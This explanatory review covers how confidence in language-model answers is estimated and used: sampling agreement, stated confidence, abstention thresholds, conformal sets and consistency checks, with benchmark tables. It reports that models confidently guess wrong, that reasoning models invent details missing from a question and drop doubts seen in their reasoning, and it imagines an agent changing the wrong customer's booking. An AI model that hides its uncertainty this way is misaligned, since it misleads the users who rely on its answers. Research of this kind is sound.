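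Calibration varied far more than ranking. On TriviaQA, the plain number had an ECE of 0.48 for Qwen3-4B and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini. Most of that gap may reflect accuracy, which was 48% for Qwen3-4B and 89% for GPT-5-mini. HotpotQA offers a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini had similar accuracy there, at 56% and 62%. Their ECEs were 0.32 and 0.12, a gap too large for the difference in accuracy to explain, so GPT-5-mini does seem to state its confidence more accurately.

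Repeating the question five times and averaging the confidences by answer cut the average ECE of the plain stated confidence from 0.235 to 0.121. But it worsened calibration where the model was already nearly always right, raising GPT-5-mini's ECE on CoQA from 0.010 to 0.108. This may be because even one differing answer pulls the averaged confidence well below 95%. If so, the averaged score partly measures agreement, although Wang and Zhang classify it as stated confidence.

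### Combining statements with samples

DiNCo, a method from 2026, deals with models that give high confidence to several answers that cannot all be right. In the version that Wang and Zhang tested, the model lists five candidate answers with a confidence c for each. The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the answer y, and the others become distractors. The method then divides y's confidence by the total claimed for y and its rivals:

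normalized confidence = c(y) / max(1, c(y) + Σ c(d) × u(d) × v(d))

The sum runs over the distractors d, and both weights come from an NLI model. The weight v(d) is the probability that d and y contradict each other, averaged over both directions, so a rewording of y adds almost nothing. The weight u(d) shrinks when other distractors have the same meaning as d, so "Berlin" and "the city of Berlin" together count about once. The maximum keeps the division from raising a confidence when the total is below 1.

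A model asked where the 1936 Winter Olympics were held might give a confidence of 0.9 to Garmisch-Partenkirchen, 0.8 to Berlin and 0.3 to St. Moritz. Only one of these answers can be right, so each has a weight of 1, and the total is 2.0 if we ignore other candidates. The normalized confidence in Garmisch-Partenkirchen is therefore 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. DiNCo averages this with the agreement rate, 0.6 in the earlier example, to get a final score of 0.525.

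The normalization can help DiNCo catch self-consistent errors. If all ten samples were Berlin, but the model still gave Garmisch-Partenkirchen 0.8 when it listed candidates, Berlin would score (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725. A repeated answer with the same stated confidence and no serious rival would score 0.95. The benefit depends on the model listing the right answer and assigning it some confidence.

In other combinations, the model's own confidence has less power to override agreement among the samples. BSDetector adds 0.7 times the agreement score to 0.3 times the model's rating of its own answer, which is 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". An answer that appears in every sample therefore scores at least 0.7, even if the self-rating is 0. CoCoA, which Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, multiplies the answer's negative log-likelihood by its average dissimilarity to the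 samples. If all the samples match the answer, the product is 0 however improbable the answer was, so CoCoA cannot flag an error that is repeated in every sample. Hobelsberger and colleagues mention a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties instead of multiplying them.

SteerConf asks a model the same question under several prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident. Its score is the product of the average stated confidence μ, the share of prompts that produced the most common answer, and a steadiness factor, 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the stated confidence. If μ is 0.8, σ is 0.2 and four out of five answers match, all three factors are 0.8 and the score is 0.51.

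SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on the open questions, 0.826. VPD with five replies scored 0.825, and DiNCo scored 0.817. BSDetector scored 0.776, below the best measures of agreement alone, so adding a second signal does not guarantee an improvement. Making the method more elaborate does not guarantee one either, since methods that compare the steps of written reasoning, or that have several copies of a model argue, scored between 0.698 and 0.787.

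SteerConf's weakness is calibration. Its average ECE was 0.162, compared with 0.127 for DiNCo and 0.086 for VPD with five replies. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA it was 0.44, although the model got 96% of the questions right. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the model's strong reaction to the most cautious prompt. SteerConf also multiplies three numbers below 1, which lowers the confidence score and makes the problem worse for a model that is rarely wrong. The ranking may still be usable after recalibration.

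### Multiple choice and free text

Wang and Zhang also tested the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692, below the 0.758 for the model's plain stated confidence. The best methods, at about 0.86, were built for multiple choice. One has the model write a justification for every option before comparing them.

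Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, found the same split with more samples. They tested the three sizes of GPT-4.1 on two multiple-choice sets, SciQ and CommonSense QA, and on two sets with short free-text answers, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. For stated confidence, they prompted the model to rate its own answer. They call this score P_true, although it is a number the model reports and not the token probability that Kadavath and colleagues used. For agreement, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1 and took the best result from semantic entropy, a graph measure and kernel language entropy. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

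| Question set | Format | Stated confidence | Best sampling measure | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Four options | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| CommonSense QA | Five options | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | Free text | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| SimpleQA | Free text | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than sampling in six of seven multiple-choice comparisons, and sampling did better in seven of eight free-text comparisons. These counts include some runs with Llama 4 Maverick. A multiple-choice question already lists the rival answers that VPD has to elicit, which may help a model judge its own answer. Agreement is less informative on these questions because wrong answers can scatter over only a few options. In free text they can scatter widely, and sampling reveals this even if the model's stated confidence stays high.

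Stated confidence was sometimes badly calibrated, though this could be easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. Many answers to SimpleQA's hard questions probably deserve a confidence below 0.5, and temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

The last column of the table shows Mbacke and colleagues' proposed method. They reason that a company normally grades a set of answers before it deploys a model, and can use those grades to train a confidence score. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set. A simple classifier then uses the model's record on those questions, its stated confidence and the sampling scores to predict whether the answer is right. This combination ranked answers best in 14 of the 15 comparisons,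 and its ECE never exceeded 0.04.

The classifier usually beat the better single signal by a modest margin, between 0.01 and 0.06 for GPT-4.1. Its greater benefit is that nobody has to know in advance which signal suits the task. The samples remain important, since leaving them out lowered the AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.782 to 0.667. The classifier also needs thousands of graded questions from the same task, and it would become less reliable if the task changed after deployment.

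The comparison with APRICOT, an earlier trained method, means little. Mbacke and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.966 for it on SciQ, an average gap of about 97 points between confidence and accuracy. That looks more like a failed set-up than a fair measure of the method, and they concede that tuning would probably improve it.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

Neither of those comparisons includes sequence likelihood, which Hobelsberger and colleagues tested on the small Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.793 for the average similarity of five samples and 0.700 for the model's stated confidence. On SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, the figures were 0.836, 0.758 and 0.573. The comparison is not exact, because the methods were ranking different answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by likelihood were right, compared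 with 51% of those in the sampling test.

On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it got 65% right. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.548).

Hobelsberger and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. CoCoA had the lowest ECE on two of the four question sets, and on GSM8K it ranked answers less well than likelihood alone (0.786 against 0.838), despite needing ten extra samples. The ECE figures also warrant caution because they turned likelihoods and CoCoA scores into confidences by rescaling each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so the same answer could get a different confidence in another test set.

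Asking the model for its confidence repeatedly also had mixed results. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC for all four of Wang and Zhang's models, by more than 0.10 for Qwen3-4B. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that the AUROC fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.700 to 0.690. They combined the replies differently, dividing the total confidence in the majority answer by the total confidence in all the answers. If the model states nearly the same confidence every time, that score is close to the agreement rate. Similarly, Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence hardly ever changed the result.

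Ou and colleagues rank agreement higher than Wang and Zhang do. They tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and found the degree and eigenvalue measures best overall. In Wang and Zhang's tests, SteerConf, DiNCo and repeated VPD all beat both measures on average. The two groups used different tasks and compared these measures with mostly different methods, so each ranking holds only for the tasks and methods it covers.

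### Choosing a signal

A tester who can get token probabilities should start with sequence likelihood for short answers, because it needs no extra queries. A tester who can get only text should choose a method based on the question format. On multiple-choice questions, asking the model to spread its confidence over the options takes one reply and will probably beat five samples. On short factual questions, sampling is worth the extra queries for most of the models tested, and asking for a VPD-style distribution in each sample adds only a few tokens. GPT-5-mini is the exception, but one model is too few to show whether sampling is less useful for stronger models in general.

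Price can change which measure is the better choice. Sampling a reasoning model five times means paying for five chains of reasoning, while asking it to state its confidence adds one line to a single response. A company that handles thousands of similar questions a day can grade a few thousand answers to train a combined score and spread the cost across those questions, but someone with a single question can't.

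These recommendations apply to single questions with short answers, which make up nearly all of the benchmarks, with HumanEval's programs the main exception. A report may contain forty claims, and readers cannot tell from one stated confidence which of them are doubtful. Wang and Zhang add that in agents and long conversations, uncertainty builds up from earlier steps, such as a misread request or a failed tool call, and that methods such as VPD may no longer fully apply. For example, an agent could be rightly confident about the last line of its report after changing the wrong customer's booking three steps earlier.

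## How can a system use these scores to decide when not to answer?

A hospital's dosage system can show the answers with high confidence scores and send the rest to a pharmacist. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system answers when a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the case on. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory in 2010 for programs that sort things into classes, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

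### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both depend on the threshold. Model A, from the calibration example, got four of its five answers right at a confidence of 0.9 and two of five at 0.6. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 40%. If it answers only at 0.9, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 20%. Model B, with a confidence of 0.6 in every answer, has no useful threshold, because any value either allows all ten answers or blocks them all.

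A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For a large test with Model A's proportions and ties broken at random, the area is about 0.26. Model B's area is 0.40, because dropping answers at random leaves the error rate unchanged. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give an area of about 0.09. The area could not reach 0, because 40% of the answers are wrong and some of them must be included at high coverage.

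The area under the curve, like the Brier score, reflects accuracy as well as ranking. A model that gets 10% of its answers wrong and has the same confidence in all of them gets an area of 0.10, far better than Model A's, even though its confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A single point on the curve can also mislead. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat low coverage as a failure unless the risk is reported with it. Low risk is also of little use if the system answers only 3% of questions.

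When the confidence score is the agreement rate, even the strictest threshold lets self-consistent errors through.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)c. This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make the system answer only above a chosen threshold t, the cost of an error therefore has to be

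c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Someone who thinks a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right dose does good should want to see only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right.

When a system abstains, a person usually has to handle the case. If each abstention therefore loses h points, and each wrong answer loses c, the break-even probability falls to (c − h) / (1 + c). For example, if a wrong answer loses 9 points and a pharmacist's check loses 1, the system should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.8.

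This rule needs calibrated scores. Model A gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, but only four of them (80%) are right. At a threshold of 0.85, where an error loses 5.67 points, the model would answer all five questions and score 4 − 5.67 = −1.67, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining. Platt scaling lowers the 0.9 to 0.8, so the same rule then makes the model abstain.

Someone also has to check the threshold on graded answers, and it takes many of them to show that the risk is low. If 30 graded answers above a threshold fixed in advance contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true selective risk is still 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 graded answers without an error.

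### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Benchmarks that report only accuracy do not penalize errors. The break-even probability is therefore zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under accuracy grading, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

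A model has to learn facts such as birthdays one by one, because no pattern links them. Kalai and colleagues show that, after pre-training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, they expect at least 20% of the model's birthday claims to be wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases. But developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

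*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that more hallucination tests are unlikely to help while the main benchmarks reward guessing. It proposes that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and penalize errors by t / (1 − t). A cautious model does best under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, but stating the threshold lets one model adapt and do best at every threshold. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

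The arithmetic of the incentive is beyond dispute, but its effect on models is less certain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but argues that new scoring rules directly affect training only when a benchmark is also used as training data. For example, developers have used GSM8K's arithmetic problems for reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero for any response that lacks the right number. For other benchmarks, a new rule would work only if developers cared enough about the new score to change how they train.

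A penalty also can't improve a confidence score's discrimination. Under any penalty, Model B would still answer all ten questions or none. Penalties can move a model along its risk-coverage curve, but lowering the curve requires better knowledge or a better confidence score. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* correctly says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but the post's claim doesn't establish how many right answers a real model would have to withhold.

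Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A date that is one day off counts as just as wrong as a recommendation of a fatal dose. Some responses don't fit neatly into any category, such as a biography with one false sentence in fifty, or a reply that hedges or asks what the user meant. They also accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the application, so any threshold in a general benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary.

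### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should abstain however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Agreement among ten sampled answers may not reveal the problem, because a model that assumes a 20-kilogram dog every time will answer 100 mg in all of them.

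AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or missing a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary math and science problems. A response counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know" or points out what is missing. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether responses abstained and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

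The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from, so differences in size or pre-training can't explain the results. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including on math and science questions, where reasoning models should be strongest. When one of the reasoning models got a larger budget of reasoning tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell. It often made up details missing from the question. The written reasoning also contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable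 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem has no solution, but the models still fail to abstain.

Another comparison suggests that the training reward is one cause of lower abstention. Tülu 3, an open series of models, has a released copy from each stage of post-training. The models abstained less after the stage that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view of incentives, although the incentive here is the training reward rather than a public leaderboard.

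These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% figure is based on only two pairs. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. A system prompt that described when to abstain recovered part of the loss, raising recall without making the models much more likely to abstain wrongly.

### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

More often, a question has an answer and the model may not know it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test this with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Each model answers without search tools, and its instructions say to answer only if it is confident. Its score is

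index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the break-even confidence threshold is 0.5. The instructions don't state this threshold, though Kalai and colleagues would want them to. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure therefore scores lower, because it skips questions it is more likely than not to get right.

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. A model that gets nearly every question right but never declines to answer would have a rate close to 100%. Selective risk corresponds to a different figure, the error rate among the questions that the model answers.

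| Model | Index | Right | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | about −10 | 39% | 81% | about 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | about 49% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 20 | 57% | 86% | about 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 26 | about 46% | 36% | about 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 43 | 67% | about 73% | about 26% |

The first two rows come from Jackson and colleagues' launch results of November 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero. The other rows come from Artificial Analysis, except for the two hallucination rates in April 2026, which come from BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from the rest of the row, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

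BB.lv called GPT-5.5's rate of 86% shockingly high compared with Opus 4.7's 36%. The gap in selective risk is much smaller. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question and was wrong in about 39% of its answers, while Opus 4.7 answered about 65% of the questions and was wrong in about 30% of its answers. Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. Opus 4.7 leads when the penalty is 1 point, but GPT-5.5 would lead if it were less than about 0.65.

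Recent gains come more from greater accuracy than from declining to answer more often. Fable 5.1 answers two thirds of the questions correctly but gives a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the rest. With a 9-point penalty for each error, it would score around −150, far below the 0 it would get for answering nothing, although it might answer less if it were told about the penalty. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* also attributes that model's 13 points, a record at the time, mainly to accuracy.

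GPT-6 Astra scored 44 points, narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1. Both scores appear to predate a revision in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of reliability on its own, because a model can lower its rate by abstaining. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines most questions. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, and that index would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to recognize the limits of their knowledge, uses a score that gives no credit to a model that only abstains. The more a model abstains, the more its score depends on how many right answers it gives.

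### Conformal prediction

Selective prediction deals with doubt by withholding the answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, deals with it by giving several answers, so that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. The split version takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, for example 99 of them. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each question a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the right answer fits the model's output.
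3. Choose a target, such as 90%. Multiply it by the number of questions plus one, round up, and take the score in that place when the scores run from smallest to largest. For 99 questions, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than this cutoff.

The right answer to the new question also has a score, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. Tied scores can only raise that chance. None of this depends on how good the model is. Researchers call the probability that the set contains the right answer "coverage", but "containment" avoids confusion where coverage already means the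 share of questions answered.

### A reliability level from repeated answers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, builds the nonconformity score from sample agreement. The tester draws ten answers to each question, groups those that match and ranks the groups from largest to smallest. The score is the right answer's rank, or infinity if the model never gave it. Suppose the right answer ranked first on 80 of the 99 calibration questions, second on 12 and third on 4, and did not appear on 3. The 90th smallest score is 2, so the system returns the two most common answers to each new question.

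Mouzouni's "reliability level" reverses the calculation and asks what target the single most common answer can meet:

reliability level = calibration questions on which the vote is right / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration questions, so the level in the example is 80/100, or 80%. Apart from the added 1, the level is the accuracy of self-consistency voting. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and 83.4% on MMLU. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the family, reached 89.8% and 66.5%. A company that required 90% for arithmetic could accept GPT-4.1 but would reject GPT-4.1-nano.

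Mouzouni split each benchmark into calibration questions and test questions, which makes it possible to check the levels. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Reliability level | Vote accuracy on test questions | Containment (target 90%) | No right answer in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 15.2% |
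| BigBench (film recommendations) | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% | 26.8% |

Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the vote will be right, and says the two differ by at most 1/(n + 1) for n calibration questions, or 0.2 percentage points for 500. But the level was 3.6 points too high on MMLU, with 500 questions, and 5.3 points too high on HumanEval, with 82. The bound holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and a tester has just one, which is subject to sampling error. That error matters more with the 50 to 100 spot checks Mouzouni recommends. If 45 of 50 answers are right, the reliability level is 88%, but an ordinary 95% lower confidence limit is only about 80%. The 80% figure is the better one for a buyer who wants a safe minimum.

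The HumanEval and TruthfulQA rows also rely on more grading than a deployed system could get. For HumanEval, the only possible answers were "passes the tests" and "fails the tests", so a set of two contains the right one if any of the ten programs passed. For TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 sorted its own sampled answers into correct and incorrect before they were counted. GSM8K and MMLU are better evidence for a black-box method, because a simple program can match numbers and option letters without knowing which answer is right.

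### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee for conformal sets is an average over questions. A system's sets could contain the right answer every time on the easiest 80% of questions and only half the time on the hardest 20%, and still meet a 90% target. A nurse who asked one of the hard questions would then have a 50% chance of getting a set that contains the right answer, and she couldn't learn this from the guarantee.

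The calibration questions must also resemble the ones the system will face. A level calibrated on school arithmetic is a poor guide to a tax office's questions, and Mouzouni advises calibrating on queries from the domain where the system will be used. A later change to the model or its users can also invalidate the calibration.

Even a set that contains the right answer may not settle the question. If a nurse sees daily limits of both 3 and 4 grams, she still has to look the drug up. For her purposes the system has abstained, although it has narrowed the search.

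A method that returns only sampled answers cannot include an answer that the model never produces. GPT-4.1 missed the 90% target on MMLU, BigBench and HumanEval because, on each, it failed to produce a right answer to more than 10% of the questions. In such cases the cutoff should be infinite, and the system should return every possible answer. On MMLU that means all four options, which always include the right one but don't help the user choose. Mouzouni's experiments returned only sampled answers, so the guarantee did not hold.

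Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model and points out that containment was at least 93% on questions the model got right at least once in 20 samples. That figure excludes the questions on which the method is bound to fail, and a user cannot tell which those are. Elsewhere, the paper twice gives a containment of about 98% for GPT-4.1 on MMLU, which can't be right for all the questions if the model never found the answer to 15.2% of them.

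Self-consistent errors don't produce larger sets, contrary to the paper's claim that a model's errors become visible that way. When all ten samples agree, there is no second answer to add, so the set contains only one. GPT-4.1's sets on MMLU held one or two answers and averaged 1.11, so about 89% held only one. About 16% of all sets missed the right answer. Even if every two-answer set was among those, at least 5% of the questions had a single, unanimous, wrong answer. A system that answered whenever the set held one answer would give users all of those wrong answers.

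## What can be learned by asking reworded or logically linked questions?

A model might name Berlin as the host of the 1936 Winter Olympics in all ten samples, yet answer "no" when asked whether Berlin hosted those Games. The answers contradict each other, so the user knows one is wrong without looking anything up. Asking the first question another hundred times might never have revealed the mistake.

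### From software testing to language models

Software engineers have long used the same idea to test programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, the shortest distance a route planner finds between two towns is hard to check, but if every road runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program returns 412 km one way and 405 km the other, it has a bug. T. Y. Chen and colleagues called this method metamorphic testing in a 1998 report.

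Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI models whose decisions people cannot grade, either because the model is better at the task than they are or because the truth isn't known yet. A check consists of a relation P between questions and a relation Q that the right answers must then have. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, a consistent model satisfies

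P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For the route planner, P means that the second question reverses the first, and Q means that the two distances are equal. One violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves much less, because a model's wrong answers may be consistent with each other.

Failed checks therefore establish a minimum error rate but not a maximum. Suppose every question has one right answer, and a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question in 20% of cases. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. The true error rate could be 10% or 60%.

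The simplest consistency check for a language model is to paraphrase the prompt. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether models would fill in the same word when a fact was stated in different ways. Logical checks go further by linking questions that have different answers.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested consistency in chess, where software already plays far better than people. Their subject, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position does not change its value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After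 that move was played, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions per move cut the failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that evolved positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random testing did, so random testing understates the problem. Leela remains an excellent player, which shows that a model can perform very well on average and still contradict itself.

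Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting by asking GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years ahead. They checked whether the forecasts were consistent under negation and paraphrase, whether quantities moved in the only possible direction (the 100-meter world record cannot get slower), and whether conditional probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

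| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness explains little of this inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues sent an identical question four times instead of four wordings of it, they got less than a fifth as many strong violations. The last column shows the results when a prompt told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Results improved on the negation check but not on the others. Two checks had five more failures each, out of 104 and 51 sets of questions, which could be chance.

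The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each record, all clearly better or clearly worse than the original, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Such contradictions reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right decision, but a model that refused bail to everyone would pass this check.

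### Betting against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues measured each kind of violation on its own scale, so failures on different checks were hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) replaced those scales with a single measure based on betting. If a model gives both parties in a two-party election a 60% chance of winning, someone who bets against both at those odds will make money whoever wins. That guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, measures the inconsistency.

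In the betting, the model's forecast for an event is the opening price, p₀. A bettor may move the price to p, and then receives ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. The bettor therefore makes money by moving the price towards the outcome and loses money by moving it away. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee whatever the outcome. Consistent forecasts allow no guaranteed profit, so their score is zero.

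Suppose the model gives an event a probability of a and gives its opposite b. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p. The total profit is then ln(p² / (a(1 − b))) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)) if it doesn't. Raising p increases one and lowers the other, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. Solving for that point gives

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

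For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.01. For 0.89 and 0.01, they are 0.939 and 0.033, and V is about 0.06. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, but the second contradiction is more serious. In the second pair, one answer implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen and the other implies a 1% chance, a difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer. In the first pair, the answers put the chance of the event at 50% and 40%.

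Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01. By that standard o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from prediction websites.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

A measure that doesn't require known outcomes would be most useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency does so, using forecasters built from eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended but before the test. GPT-4o wrote the linked questions, and another model call filtered out sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

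The table lists the ten checks, where F(P) is the forecast probability that P will happen. The next two columns show the correlation, across forecasters, between average arbitrage score and Brier score. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column, derived from the conditions, shows how a forecaster that answered 0.5 to everything would do.

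| Check | Condition | Website questions | News questions | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
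| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |

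Paleka and colleagues say that some checks correlate above 0.9 with accuracy, but their support for this is a single figure, the 0.92 for the conditional check on website questions. A second inconsistency measure, based on standard deviations, gave 0.87 for the same check and questions. With ten checks, two measures, two question sets and few forecasters, the highest correlation probably overstates the relationship. Some checks gave almost no information about accuracy.

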